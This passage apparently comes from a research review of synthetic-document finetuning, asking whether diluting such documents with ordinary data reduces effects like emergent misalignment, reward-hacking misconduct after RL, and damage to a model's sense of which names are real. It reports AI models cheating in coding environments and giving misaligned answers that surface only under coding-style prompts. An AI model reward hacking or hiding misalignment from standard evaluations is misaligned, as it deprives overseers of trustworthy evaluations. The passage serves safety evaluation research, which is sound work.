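However, the total number of documents was similar across the mixtures, so the 99% mixture contained only about 1,500 synthetic documents. It would be surprising if so few had as much effect as 56,000. The effect might come from something all three mixtures share, such as training a finished assistant on raw documents. An arm trained on ordinary text alone would have tested this.

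There is evidence that this kind of training damages a model's ability to tell real names from made-up ones. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on documents about an AI's hidden habits, then asked it whether various people, companies and products were real. Before training, it rated real names 78 percentage points more likely to be real than made-up ones. Afterward the gap was 23 points, although the made-up names were unrelated to the documents.

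When they trained the pretrained version of Llama instead and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant, the gap was 66 points. Jose and Stastny started each document with a masked tag. Doing this removed much of the damage in a smaller model, so their model may have been damaged less than these figures suggest.

Dilution did appear to help in the study that Jose and Stastny set out to replicate, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about reward hacking and then let them learn to cheat in the company's coding environments. According to Jose and Stastny, one set of documents, which linked reward hacking with misalignment, had no effect on misconduct before reinforcement learning when it made up only 1% of the mixture. Once the models learned to cheat, the misconduct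 spread strongly, revealing an effect of the diluted documents that had not been visible before.

Dilution is partly meant to make the new claim less prominent. Højmark and colleagues left it out of their work on grader beliefs because they wanted the claim to be readily available to the model. A low misconduct score after dilution may therefore mean that the model has learned less, or only that what it learned comes up less often.

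Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and finetuned GPT-4o on the mixture. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%.

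This check needs no further training, only prompts that resemble the original data. For a model trained on diluted documents, the equivalent would be to write the test questions in the style and vocabulary of those documents before concluding that the dilution had worked.
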